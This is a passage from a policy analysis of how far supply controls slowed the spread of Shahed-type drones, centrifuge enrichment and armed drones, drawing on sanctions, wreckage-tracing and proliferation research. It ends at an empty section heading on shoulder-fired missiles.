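- A Russian fragmentation warhead replaced the Iranian armour-piercing one.
- The engine was now a Chinese-made version of the Limbach design.

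The factory's operator, Kupol, bought engines from Xiamen Limbach through intermediaries in China and Russia, according to the Wisconsin Project. Alabuga also moved away from Mado. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* cites a Ukrainian officer who reported in 2023 that Russian-built drones were using Micropilot's engine instead. Russia therefore had alternatives to Iran for the most important parts within about a year of the deal, and stopping Iranian exports would no longer have stopped production.

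Russia has since gone well beyond copying. To counter Ukrainian jamming of the drone's satellite navigation, Russian and Chinese suppliers increased its antenna from four elements in 2023 to sixteen in 2025. The Geran-3 had a Chinese jet engine in the old airframe, but that airframe was too weak for sharp manoeuvres at the higher speed. The Geran-4 and Geran-5, both introduced in 2026, have new airframes.

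The United States sanctioned Xiamen Limbach only in October 2024, about a year after Izhevsk started buying engines. Shortly before the sanctions, Fujian Delong had set up another Limbach company in the city of Xi'an. As of December 2025, neither Fujian Delong nor Congming Chen was under American or EU sanctions. Ukraine identified the Chinese firm Telefly as the maker of a jet engine in a Russian drone in September 2025, but fourteen months later the company was still not on the American, EU, British or Ukrainian sanctions lists, according to *Ukraine listed a Chinese Telefly jet engine in a Russian drone* (Vivdych, 2026).

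### The American and Chinese versions

The United States built its own version of the Shahed by reverse-engineering one recovered in Ukraine, work that a small Defense Department team began during the Biden administration. Jacobs's *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech* cites former defence officials who said this was the first time the American military had reverse-engineered a foreign technology for its own use since it copied a Soviet pontoon bridge about half a century earlier.

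The result was the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS. The Pentagon unveiled it in July 2025 and first used it in combat in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026), published that day. It is less capable than the Shahed in some respects, with a range of about 800 kilometres and a warhead of 9 to 18 kilograms. A Pentagon fact sheet put the price at $10,000 to $55,000, according to FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*. The government owns the design and can give it to as many manufacturers as it likes. It is also testing whether production can move closer to the fighting. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) describes a $9 million contract for Machina to show that its robots can build the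 drone at remote sites.

China showed its own version, the Feilong-300D, at an air show in 2024. CSIS calls it a Shahed copycat, but the similar shape is not enough to establish whether Chinese engineers had a specimen, Iranian help or only photographs to work from.

Iran, Russia and the United States took very different amounts of time to make their copies. Iran had to work from smuggled engines and took about six years from the first shipment to advertise a copy. Russia bought a licence with training and was mass-producing within a year. The United States faced no sanctions and has a far stronger aircraft industry than Iran or Russia, yet almost three and a half years passed between the first recovery of wreckage in Ukraine and the first use of LUCAS. Michael Horowitz, whose theory of adoption capacity stresses money and organisation, helped lead the project at the Pentagon and said the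 United States had been spending "zero dollars" on such weapons. A slow copy therefore does not necessarily show that controls are working, because the copier may not have been trying.

### Why the electronics get through

Iran and Russia can copy an engine, but they still import nearly all the drone's electronics. The best evidence comes from Conflict Armament Research, whose field teams photograph recovered weapons, record the markings on each component and ask the manufacturer where it went. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), written with the organisation for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, covers nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-136s and Russian versions, which the teams examined between 2022 and 2024. The teams identified the brand of more than 1,400 components. All but 15 of these came from companies headquartered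 outside Iran and Russia, in 13 countries.

Investigators using this method see only the surviving wreckage they can get access to. Some components are counterfeit, and a brand's home country is often not where the chip was made, since many firms have their chips produced in factories elsewhere. This matters most for claims about American parts. In the organisation's sample, 48 percent of the components in Iranian drones carried American brands. The Takshashila Institution cites a leaked Alabuga document that lists about 140 electronic and connector components per drone, some 80 percent of them American. The first figure is based on pieces found in wreckage and the second on a factory's parts list, so they need not agree.

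New parts also reach Shaheds within months of being made. A drone recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made that January. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* reports that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, told officials in Washington that drones used in late March 2026 contained American components from late 2025. He was arguing for tighter controls, but his claim is close to what independent investigators had found earlier.

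The manufacturer typically sells a large batch of components legally to an authorised distributor, which sells some of them to a retailer in mainland China or Hong Kong. The retailer ships them to Iran or Russia, and a shell company pays. US Treasury investigators found that nearly all the American and European parts in early Shaheds had taken this kind of route. The components often have no serial numbers and are used in many civilian products, so a manufacturer cannot easily tell which customer passed them on.

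The licensing rules are weakest at this point. "Catch-all" rules, which can require a licence even for an unlisted item, work only if the exporter knows or suspects that the item will go into a weapon. Between February 2022 and April 2025, Conflict Armament Research sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Companies and governments often replied that the part had not been under export control when it was sold.

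One of these traces shows that parts from a single sale can turn up in weapons years later. The teams found a Japanese component in a Shahed in Ukraine in 2023, and the manufacturer confirmed that UN investigators had seen the same model in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The components came from a batch sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017, before that company was sanctioned. Sanctioning the company later could stop further sales but could not recover the parts already shipped.

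Sellers are also easy to replace. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a group of Hong Kong front companies linked to Hamed Dehghan, a Tehran trader who supplies Iran's drone programme. A year later he had a completely new set. Higher prices do little to deter buyers either. One type of German transistor found in Shaheds sells on eBay for as little as $20, and a smuggler who charged five times as much would add only $80 to the drone's cost.

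Governments have at least identified the right goods. In February 2024 the G7 and the European Union updated a list of items that Russia's arms industry especially wants, to help exporters spot suspicious orders. The list covered more than 90 percent of the components in the weapons that Conflict Armament Research checked against it. The organisation also traced hundreds of supply chains back to a handful of large distributors. Tightening controls on these distributors is probably the most promising option, because a government can watch a few of them far more closely than thousands of retailers. This works less well as China makes more of the parts itself, and Conflict Armament Research told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese components were becoming noticeably more common in Shahed-type drones.

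China began requiring licences for some drone engines and parts in November 2026. Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones* quotes Vlasiuk as saying that the rules do not cover anti-jamming antennas, navigation modules or servos.

Pressure on imports can also lead a country to make its own parts. In a Russian Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024, 29 percent of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 percent of those dated 2023. Some of this difference would exist without sanctions, because imported parts take longer to reach the factory, so the newest parts in any missile tend to be local. Even so, Russia seems to have replaced many foreign parts in the missile while still importing them for a drone it builds in far larger numbers.

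### Output and cost

Most of the published figures come from governments at war, leaked documents or estimates whose basis is unclear.

| Date | Figure | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Russia plans 2,400 drones a year; kits cost $193,000 each | C4ADS | Leaked contract, not verified |
| January–August 2024 | At least 4,700 drones built at Alabuga | Hayes | Outside estimate |
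| March 2026 | Up to 5,500 drones a month at Alabuga | FlightGlobal | Upper figure; a Ukrainian estimate is 5,000 |
| March 2026 | LUCAS costs $10,000 to $55,000 | FlightGlobal | Pentagon figure |
| 2026 | Five LUCAS manufacturers, each set up for about 300 a month | Jacobs | Former official's account of capacity, not output |
| April 2026 | Iran has 80,000 Shaheds and can make 400 a day | Takshashila Institution | Disputed |
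| May 2026 | A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000 to produce | Hindustan Times | Analysts' estimate |
| November 2026 | Russia can launch up to 6,500 jet drones in the month | Kyiv Independent | Disputed; claim by Ukraine's prime minister |

The Iranian figures deserve particular caution. A rate of 400 a day would be about 12,000 a month, more than double the highest estimate for Alabuga, and Iran fired only a little over 2,000 Shaheds in the first weeks of the 2026 war. The prime minister's figure is for capacity, but Russia fired 530 jet drones in August. The growth in ordinary Gerans is easier to believe because several estimates show it. Alabuga made nearly 600 drones a month in early 2024, three times the rate in the contract, and by March 2026 it was making perhaps nine times as many.

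### Did controls slow the Shahed?

The best evidence for a delay is the gap between December 2014, when Iran displayed the drone, and 2019, when attackers first used a drone from the same family on a large scale. The Wisconsin Project suggests that Iran may have been short of engines or other components. Smuggled engines and a small workshop could keep a few reusable reconnaissance drones flying, but could not supply an arsenal of single-use drones. If Iran was short of engines, restrictions on a fairly ordinary engine may have delayed mass use by several years.

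A shortage of Limbach L550 engines alone cannot explain why the Shahed-131, used in 2019, did not appear sooner, because it has a different engine of Western design. Mado and Micropilot sold both engines, and both may have been scarce until Chinese suppliers could help. But Iran may also have spent those years improving the guidance, or had no pressing use for the drone.

Controls may also have made the drones worse. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they could not stop the trade and aimed to raise its costs, and Kerri Bitsoff, a former Treasury official, said that this included forcing Russia and Iran to use poorer Chinese parts. Khomenko reports in *Russian Shahed Engines Fail Mid-Flight, Unlike Iranian Originals* that, according to a Ukrainian volunteer group that repairs captured engines, the Russian-made ones last only four to five hours and some Chinese ones as little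 as an hour and a half. At the Shahed's usual speed of about 185 kilometres an hour, a five-hour engine would carry the drone just over 900 kilometres, less than half its advertised range. However, engines from crashed drones are an unreliable sample, and Russia may also have decided that an engine for a single flight does not need to last.

The Wisconsin Project argues that governments should also have examined who was buying Limbach. Once a foreign company owns a manufacturer, the two can share know-how without shipping goods across a border, so they may never need an export licence. The project thinks the 2017 takeover should have worried officials, given Iran's earlier purchases and the copies already on sale in China. That concern is reasonable, but by then Mado had been advertising its version for six years and Xiamen Limbach had existed for five. Blocking the takeover could have limited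 the flow of expertise from Germany, but Iran already had the design. The 2011 sale would have been a better time to act, but hardly anyone then considered small piston engines sensitive, and it is unclear whether the buyer was a German or Chinese citizen.

Mado's production and purchasing records from 2014 to 2019 would be the best evidence of whether controls caused the gap. Finished airframes waiting for engines, followed by a jump in output when Chinese castings arrived, would strongly support the case that controls delayed production. Spare engines in storage would mean the gap had another cause. For electronics, researchers could compare the dates stamped on components with the dates of the attacks. Effective controls should lengthen that interval, or at least raise the price of parts. In the two examples from 2023 and 2026, the interval was about three months or a little more. This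 gives no sign of a growing delay, but both are among the fastest cases and are weak evidence about the average.

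## Inputs that copying cannot do without: uranium enrichment

Russia's drone factories needed an alternative to Iranian engines and found one in China within about a year. A state that wants an atomic bomb cannot find alternative suppliers so easily, and supporters of producer controls often cite nuclear weapons as their strongest example.

They usually explain this success by a chokepoint, an input that is needed, scarce and hard to replace. AI chips are a more recent candidate. The third condition is the most likely to fail, because the copier may learn to make the input or find a design that doesn't need it. An input that was a chokepoint in 1950 may therefore not be one in 1980. The Limbach engine, for example, stopped being hard to replace once Mado and several Chinese firms could make it.

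### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon releases energy through a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms give off neutrons that split more atoms. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain one. Bomb-makers use uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment means raising that share. Because uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the rest of the uranium, engineers have to separate it by a very slight difference in weight. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and engineers extract it from the used fuel in a step called reprocessing. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

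Enrichment was once a chokepoint. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineering professor at MIT, wrote that the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Few states could afford such a plant, and any that built one would have struggled to hide it.

The gas centrifuge removed much of this difficulty. It spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms move outwards. One machine separates very little, so a plant links many together. Kemp estimates that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

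### How the design got out

Soviet engineers perfected the basic centrifuge in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. The prisoners went home in 1956 knowing its principles, and within a year American, West German and Dutch researchers had learned them too. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission hired one of the former prisoners, Gernot Zippe, to reproduce the Soviet machine in Virginia. It then released his reports publicly because it doubted the design's potential and found it awkward to classify a foreigner's work.

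The United States soon regretted this and sent delegations to every centrifuge programme in the West to ask for secrecy. All of them agreed, but within a decade nine countries had working centrifuges. Kemp, who tells this history in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), says that almost all the new programmes started from Zippe's reports.

Officials had some idea of how useful secrecy was, because Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, had estimated in 1960 how long different types of country would need to make weapons material with centrifuges. It revised the estimates in 1964. Both sets appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

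| Type of country | Examples given in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without American know-how | 1964 estimate, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

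According to the 1964 figures, keeping American know-how secret would delay an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by about two. The contractor expected secrecy and export controls to contain only the poorest countries. These forecasts may have been cautious, since Union Carbide's own team of no more than 15 people, working from the Soviet design, had a small linked set of centrifuges running within 15 months.

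The American effort to keep plutonium out of circulation also helped to create new producers of enriched uranium, by giving other countries a reason to enrich their own. The United States promoted reactors that were poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. These reactors needed enriched fuel, which at first only the major nuclear powers could sell. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski, this strengthened the case for self-sufficiency, which was already the declared purpose of centrifuge programmes in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and elsewhere. Many of these programmes began before 1973, and dependence on one or two suppliers was at least part of the reason they started.

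### Kemp's twenty countries

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from this history that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or goods that export controls can reach. He argues that the centrifuge requires no exotic tools or materials, that the information about it has been public for decades, and that developing countries have far better industry than they had in 1960. Supply-side controls, which restrict access to technology, work only if the copier has to import something. Kemp therefore argues that policy should concentrate on demand-side measures, which try to make states not want the weapon.

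His evidence includes technical histories, formerly secret American and British studies, and interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries. In the chapter for Sokolski, he counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Seventeen started with small, simple machines, and 14 developed them without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers typically built the first prototypes in one or two years. The totals vary slightly between accounts. MIT News' *3 Questions* gives the number of programmes studied as 21, and the former British diplomat Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 independent successes.

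Success here means having a good enough centrifuge, whether or not the country produces weapons-grade uranium or builds a bomb, so Italy and Sweden both count. The definition is sensible for judging whether controls can keep the technology scarce, but it does not give the odds of getting a bomb. The count alone also does not give the odds that a country trying to build a centrifuge will succeed, because all 20 countries did.

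I have two further doubts about the count. France, Sweden, Italy, Japan and Australia had strong engineering industries when they began, so their success is weak evidence of what Libya or Syria could do. China, India and Brazil are better examples, but there are only a few of them. The count also includes programmes that relied on Zippe's reports among those "without foreign assistance", although the reports helped them considerably. Kemp could fairly reply that anyone can still read the reports and no government can take them back. I think he is right that controls cannot keep the basic design from competent states. His extension of this argument to nearly all states is plausible, but has much less evidence to support it.

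Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he thinks they still restrain the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb. Jenkins adds that, on Kemp's account, they force states to develop the machines themselves and spend time fixing what goes wrong. So Kemp thinks controls can delay the spread of these capabilities but cannot contain it.

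### The Khan network

In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers for Pakistan's weapons programme. He later built a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This looks like a simple case of a black market defeating export controls.

The purchases seem to have helped much less than the buyers hoped. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for an advanced centrifuge that was very hard to make, and the plans did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan took six years to finish its design, against an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves.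 Iran and Libya then bought from Khan and ran into the same problems. Montgomery's earlier article, *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005), concludes that Iran, Libya and North Korea had been unable to cut their development times significantly.

Sources disagree about whether these countries could have managed alone. The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* holds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges and so bought illicitly from abroad. If so, they depended on suppliers, and controls on those suppliers could have had an effect. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how, though he had an interest in playing down what his sales had achieved. Kemp notes that Pakistan and Iran had centrifuge programmes before they received foreign help, and thinks they would almost certainly have succeeded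 without it. Nobody can test this directly. The comparison of six years with two is suggestive, but the countries that took two years were often richer and better organised.

The network also exposed its customers. They all needed similar parts, so anyone who knew what one customer had ordered could recognise the orders of the others. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. They had penetrated the network so thoroughly that in 2003 they followed parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had it intercepted. Libya gave up its programme that year. Knowledge of the common design also helped saboteurs attack Iran's plant, including with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment there.

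Kemp's count cannot capture this benefit of export controls. A control that fails to stop a purchase may still force the buyer to use middlemen, false papers and a few willing workshops, which intelligence services can watch. A country that builds everything at home gives them less to watch. North Korea chose a better design than Iran and Libya did, and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery nevertheless calls the overall effect of the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. That goes too far, because Pakistan made its first bomb with uranium enriched in centrifuges, and Montgomery himself accepts that centrifuges have enlarged North Korea's arsenal, although that country's first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

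### Programmes that failed from within

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, finds that bomb programmes became slower as the technology spread, which suggests that technology was not the main barrier. All seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that have launched one since then, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average, six failed, and the outcome in Iran was still open when he wrote.

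Hymans blames management. Nuclear programmes need many scientists to cooperate, report problems honestly and use their own judgement. He argues that rulers who govern by fear and favouritism destroy these habits, and that they get worse results the harder they push. Most of the later programmes were run under such rulers.

Iraq is his most detailed example. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear programme, made scientists compete with one another and repeatedly changed the technical plan. When Kamel asked in 1987 how long the first centrifuge would take, the head of the centrifuge team thought two years but was frightened and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rushed machine broke in its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Iraq did have outside help. Kemp names Iraq and South Africa as the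 only two countries whose foreign assistance appears to have been both technically sound and timely.

Libya did even worse. It bought everything Khan had to sell, and when inspectors arrived after 2003 they found much of it still in its packing crates. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote a book on the two programmes, similarly argues in War on the Rocks that dictators like Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi weaken state institutions so that nobody can challenge them, which leaves no institution competent to build the bomb. But Montgomery notes that Gaddafi may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, in which case he had little reason to hurry.

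Kemp agrees with much of this. He told MIT News that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development programme, but he thinks this difficulty will stop only a small subset of future states. Hymans thinks it has stopped most of the recent ones. They are partly counting different things, because a country can have a good centrifuge and still be far from a bomb. One weakness of Hymans's account is that bad management is easy to find in a programme already known to have failed. He admits that the quality of state institutions is hard to measure precisely.

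He also gives controls too little credit for the slowdown. He argues that export controls and inspections became formidable only in the 1990s, some twenty years after programmes began to slow. But supplier governments were already blocking important sales in the 1970s. Under American pressure, South Korea abandoned the purchase of a French reprocessing plant, and France later withdrew from a similar deal with Pakistan. These interventions blocked or slowed the plutonium route for two countries that were seriously interested in it.

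Controls and bad management can also reinforce each other. A badly run programme may waste years trying to make a part it cannot buy, where a well-run one will find a way. Nextgov reports that Kemp allows that this may have happened in Iraq and Libya. According to research that Montgomery cites, personalist dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Supply controls may therefore work best against some of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons.

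### States that could build a bomb and have not

About half of the countries that mastered the centrifuge never built a nuclear weapon. Kemp thinks they were content to have the option and did not want to endanger their economic and political ties with countries such as the United States.

They have also made legal promises. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them or seek help in doing so. They must also accept inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Jenkins credits the treaty with most of the restraint. In 2014 he counted nine members that were known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and said that all but Iraq and Syria had chosen or been persuaded to stop well short of a bomb. This tally is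 too generous, since North Korea joined in 1985, worked on nuclear weapons while a member and announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is also hard to tell how much the treaty changes behaviour, because a government that does not want the bomb loses little by signing.

The best evidence that threats matter comes from the political scientist Nicholas Miller. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that the threat of sanctions deters governments that depend heavily on the United States from starting a weapons programme. Sanctions have rarely stopped programmes already under way, which Miller attributes to a selection effect, because the governments that go ahead are those with little to lose. American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible, and Miller's statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 supports the claim that dependent states have since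 been less likely to start a programme.

The analysis cannot easily separate the effect of threats from the effect of protection, because states that rely on American trade often rely on American troops as well. South Korea and Taiwan, Miller's two case studies, relied on both. Other priorities can also weaken the threat. The National Security Archive describes the American effort to stop Pakistan's programme as half-hearted because Washington had more pressing Cold War aims.

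### Iran's uranium

Iran had great trouble with enrichment but largely overcame it. Khan's network began supplying Iran in the late 1980s, and the programme remained largely secret until 2002. In the 1990s most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000. According to Hymans, officials then moved the date to 2005, to 2010 and to 2015. Bad designs, controls, sabotage and poor management probably all slowed the programme, but no one has found a convincing way to measure how much each contributed. A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited the programme until the United States withdrew in 2018.

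In September 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had held about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. That level is close to weapons grade, and by the agency's usual yardstick the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Hymans had suggested in 2012 that Iran might take a very long time to build a bomb or never succeed. He was wrong about how well Iranian engineers would enrich uranium, yet Iran still had no bomb, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies had said they did not believe it was building one. By then fissile material was no longer the main obstacle, and Iran's leaders had to weigh the risk that trying to finish a weapon would bring an attack.

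The same reports show what inspections can do. Until June 2025 inspectors could estimate the declared stock to within a fraction of a kilogram, which gave other governments clear warning of its growth. After the Israeli and American strikes, Iran restricted inspectors' access, and in November the agency reported that it had been unable to check the enriched uranium for five months. Inspections had detected the danger but had not stopped it, and the bombing that damaged the plants also left inspectors less sure where the material was. American forces struck Iran again from February 2026, before inspectors had accounted for the stock.

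### How much the controls explain

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and all nine have had centrifuge programmes. If they are all among the 20 countries Kemp counted, as seems likely, another 11 have acquired the technology but have no nuclear weapons today. South Africa, one of the 11, built a few bombs and dismantled them. Supply controls cannot explain the restraint of countries that already have the means to enrich uranium. Treaties, alliances, inspections, threats and a lack of need must explain most of it. It is hard to say which of these matters most, because countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy are subject to nearly all of them at once.

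Most states that could not easily build centrifuges have never shown much interest in nuclear weapons, so controls could make a difference only in a few determined countries. Controls failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea. In Iraq and Libya, they slowed programmes that were already in trouble, which left time for a war to end Iraq's programme and for interception and diplomacy to end Libya's.

A reasonable guess is that without any supply controls there would be one to three more nuclear states today, and that existing ones such as Pakistan would have built their weapons sooner. Without the alliances, treaty commitments and threats, the number could have been considerably higher, since about ten more countries could have built weapons without importing anything. The two kinds of policy overlap, however. Suppliers sell reactors and fuel on condition that the buyer accepts inspections, so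 control over supply is one reason countries admit inspectors.

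## When suppliers agree, defect or are replaced

A country that sells reactors can insist on inspections only while no rival sells the same reactor without them. Any agreement to withhold something has this weakness. Suppose five firms can each make an armed drone for $3 million, and competition keeps the price close to that. If four of them stop selling, the fifth gets all the buyers and can perhaps charge $5 million. A firm therefore gains more from breaking the agreement when the others keep to it.

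A control on established drone makers can create new producers that later defeat it by selling to the buyers those makers refuse. If a country that does not yet make drones must spend $400 million to develop one, and each sale earns $2 million above the cost of production, it needs 200 sales to recover its investment. It has little hope of that while five established firms are competing, but a fair chance if they turn away half the world's air forces.

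### Armed drones and the missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime ran into both problems. The regime sorts items into two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Category I includes any complete missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" sales of these systems and may not export factories for making them. Category II includes dual-use parts and other drones that can fly 300 kilometres, and members have more freedom to sell these.

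The founders wrote these limits in 1987 with nuclear-armed missiles in mind. Most drones then flew one-way missions to test missiles, or scouted over very short distances, so treating them as missiles made some sense. The American Reaper, which patrols for many hours, fires its weapons and flies home, later fell under the same rule as a ballistic missile because it can carry a heavy load a long way.

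Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann 2020, reprinted by Majalla). Another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019. Eleven bought from China, and only France bought from the United States. China does not belong to the regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and it claims that the drones it exports fall just below the Category I limits. The Congressional Research Service notes that press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as Category I exporters, but an Emirati official told the Service in 2018 that the country needed no policy on such exports because it neither made nor exported these systems.

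RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all thought American drones performed better, but China sold to them quickly and for less. Some were disappointed with what they bought. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2025), a country-by-country list of who has the larger reusable types, cites a 2019 American military report that crashes and maintenance problems had left Iraq with one working Chinese CH-4. Jordan reportedly put its six CH-4s up for sale. American restraint therefore kept these countries from having good armed drones for a few years.

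After Turkey tried and failed to buy armed drones from the United States, its own firms developed several models. The best known is the Bayraktar TB2, which generally costs less or performs better than its rivals, according to International Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024). When Canada stopped supplying the TB2's camera in 2020, after Azerbaijan had used the drone against Armenian forces, Turkey switched to a Turkish camera. CNAS, a Washington think tank, counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023 in its *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. By March 2025, Drone Wars counted 23 countries that had acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. That is more than five a year, compared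 with two a year from all suppliers between 2011 and 2019.

Turkey, unlike China, has belonged to the missile regime since the 1990s. The TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so the strictest rule does not apply to it. But Turkey's larger Akinci can carry more than a tonne, and Drone Wars lists Azerbaijan, Mali and Morocco among its recipients. The regime cannot punish a member that interprets its guidelines loosely.

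Purchases can also turn buyers into producers. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* reports that Serbia and Pakistan said they would use Chinese drones to start their own programmes. These programmes do not always succeed. Indonesia spent at least seven years on an armed drone before cancelling it in 2022, and has since ordered Turkish drones.

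### Who acquired armed drones

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, tested statistically which countries pursued and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Up to 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. They attribute the change to China's arrival as an exporter, which made armed drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies. China asks few questions about how a buyer will use its weapons, whereas American policy from 2015 required buyers to respect international law and not to use force unlawfully against their own people. Nine of China's eleven customers were non-democracies in the year they first acquired the drones.

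In their 2020 article, the same three political scientists say that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones from 2011 to 2019. The Indian news site ThePrint reports, from their research, that non-democracies were over four times as likely to pursue them. Some of the difference therefore arose before any seller had agreed to a deal, which suggests that non-democracies also wanted armed drones more. The effects of supply and demand are hard to separate, because a government is more likely to seek a weapon it knows it can buy. The Arab uprisings also began in 2011, and the wars that followed gave several authoritarian governments new reasons to want drones. The eightfold figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only 18 acquisitions.

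Turkey's later sales support the supply-side explanation, because a supplier with different politics brought in different buyers. Its customers have included Poland, Albania and Kosovo as well as Mali and Burkina Faso.

### The American reinterpretations of 2020 and 2025

The United States first tried to loosen the rules by agreement. From 2017 it asked its partners to move some slower drones into Category II, but the regime works by consensus and did not adopt the change. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced on its own that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone, as slow enough to qualify. The Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went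 further and said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft.

Supporters of the change argue that the old limits no longer matched the danger. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones, since they pose nothing like the nuclear threat its founders had in mind. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. His warning deserves weight because the regime has no neutral judge, and once one member has reinterpreted the text to suit its exporters, it has a weaker case for objecting when Russia or Turkey does the same.

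Commercial rivalry was an open motive for the U.S. reinterpretation of MTCR rules. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an American official who said the United States would now become "the premier drone provider" and stop leaving the market to Turkey and China. The new policy could allow the sale of more than 100 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes the change as modest and calls for more radical reform.

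The missile regime was probably never the main obstacle to American sales. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after 2020, even though the administration had removed the presumption against selling many of them. American drones are expensive and come with conditions that many buyers dislike. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy the Reapers it had bought.

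The United States first used an armed drone in combat in 2001, and ten years later only two other countries had one. Perhaps few other governments wanted armed drones yet, so the early producers' restraint explains at most part of the slow spread in that decade. After 2011, their restraint mainly determined which suppliers made the sales.

### Shoulder-fired missiles

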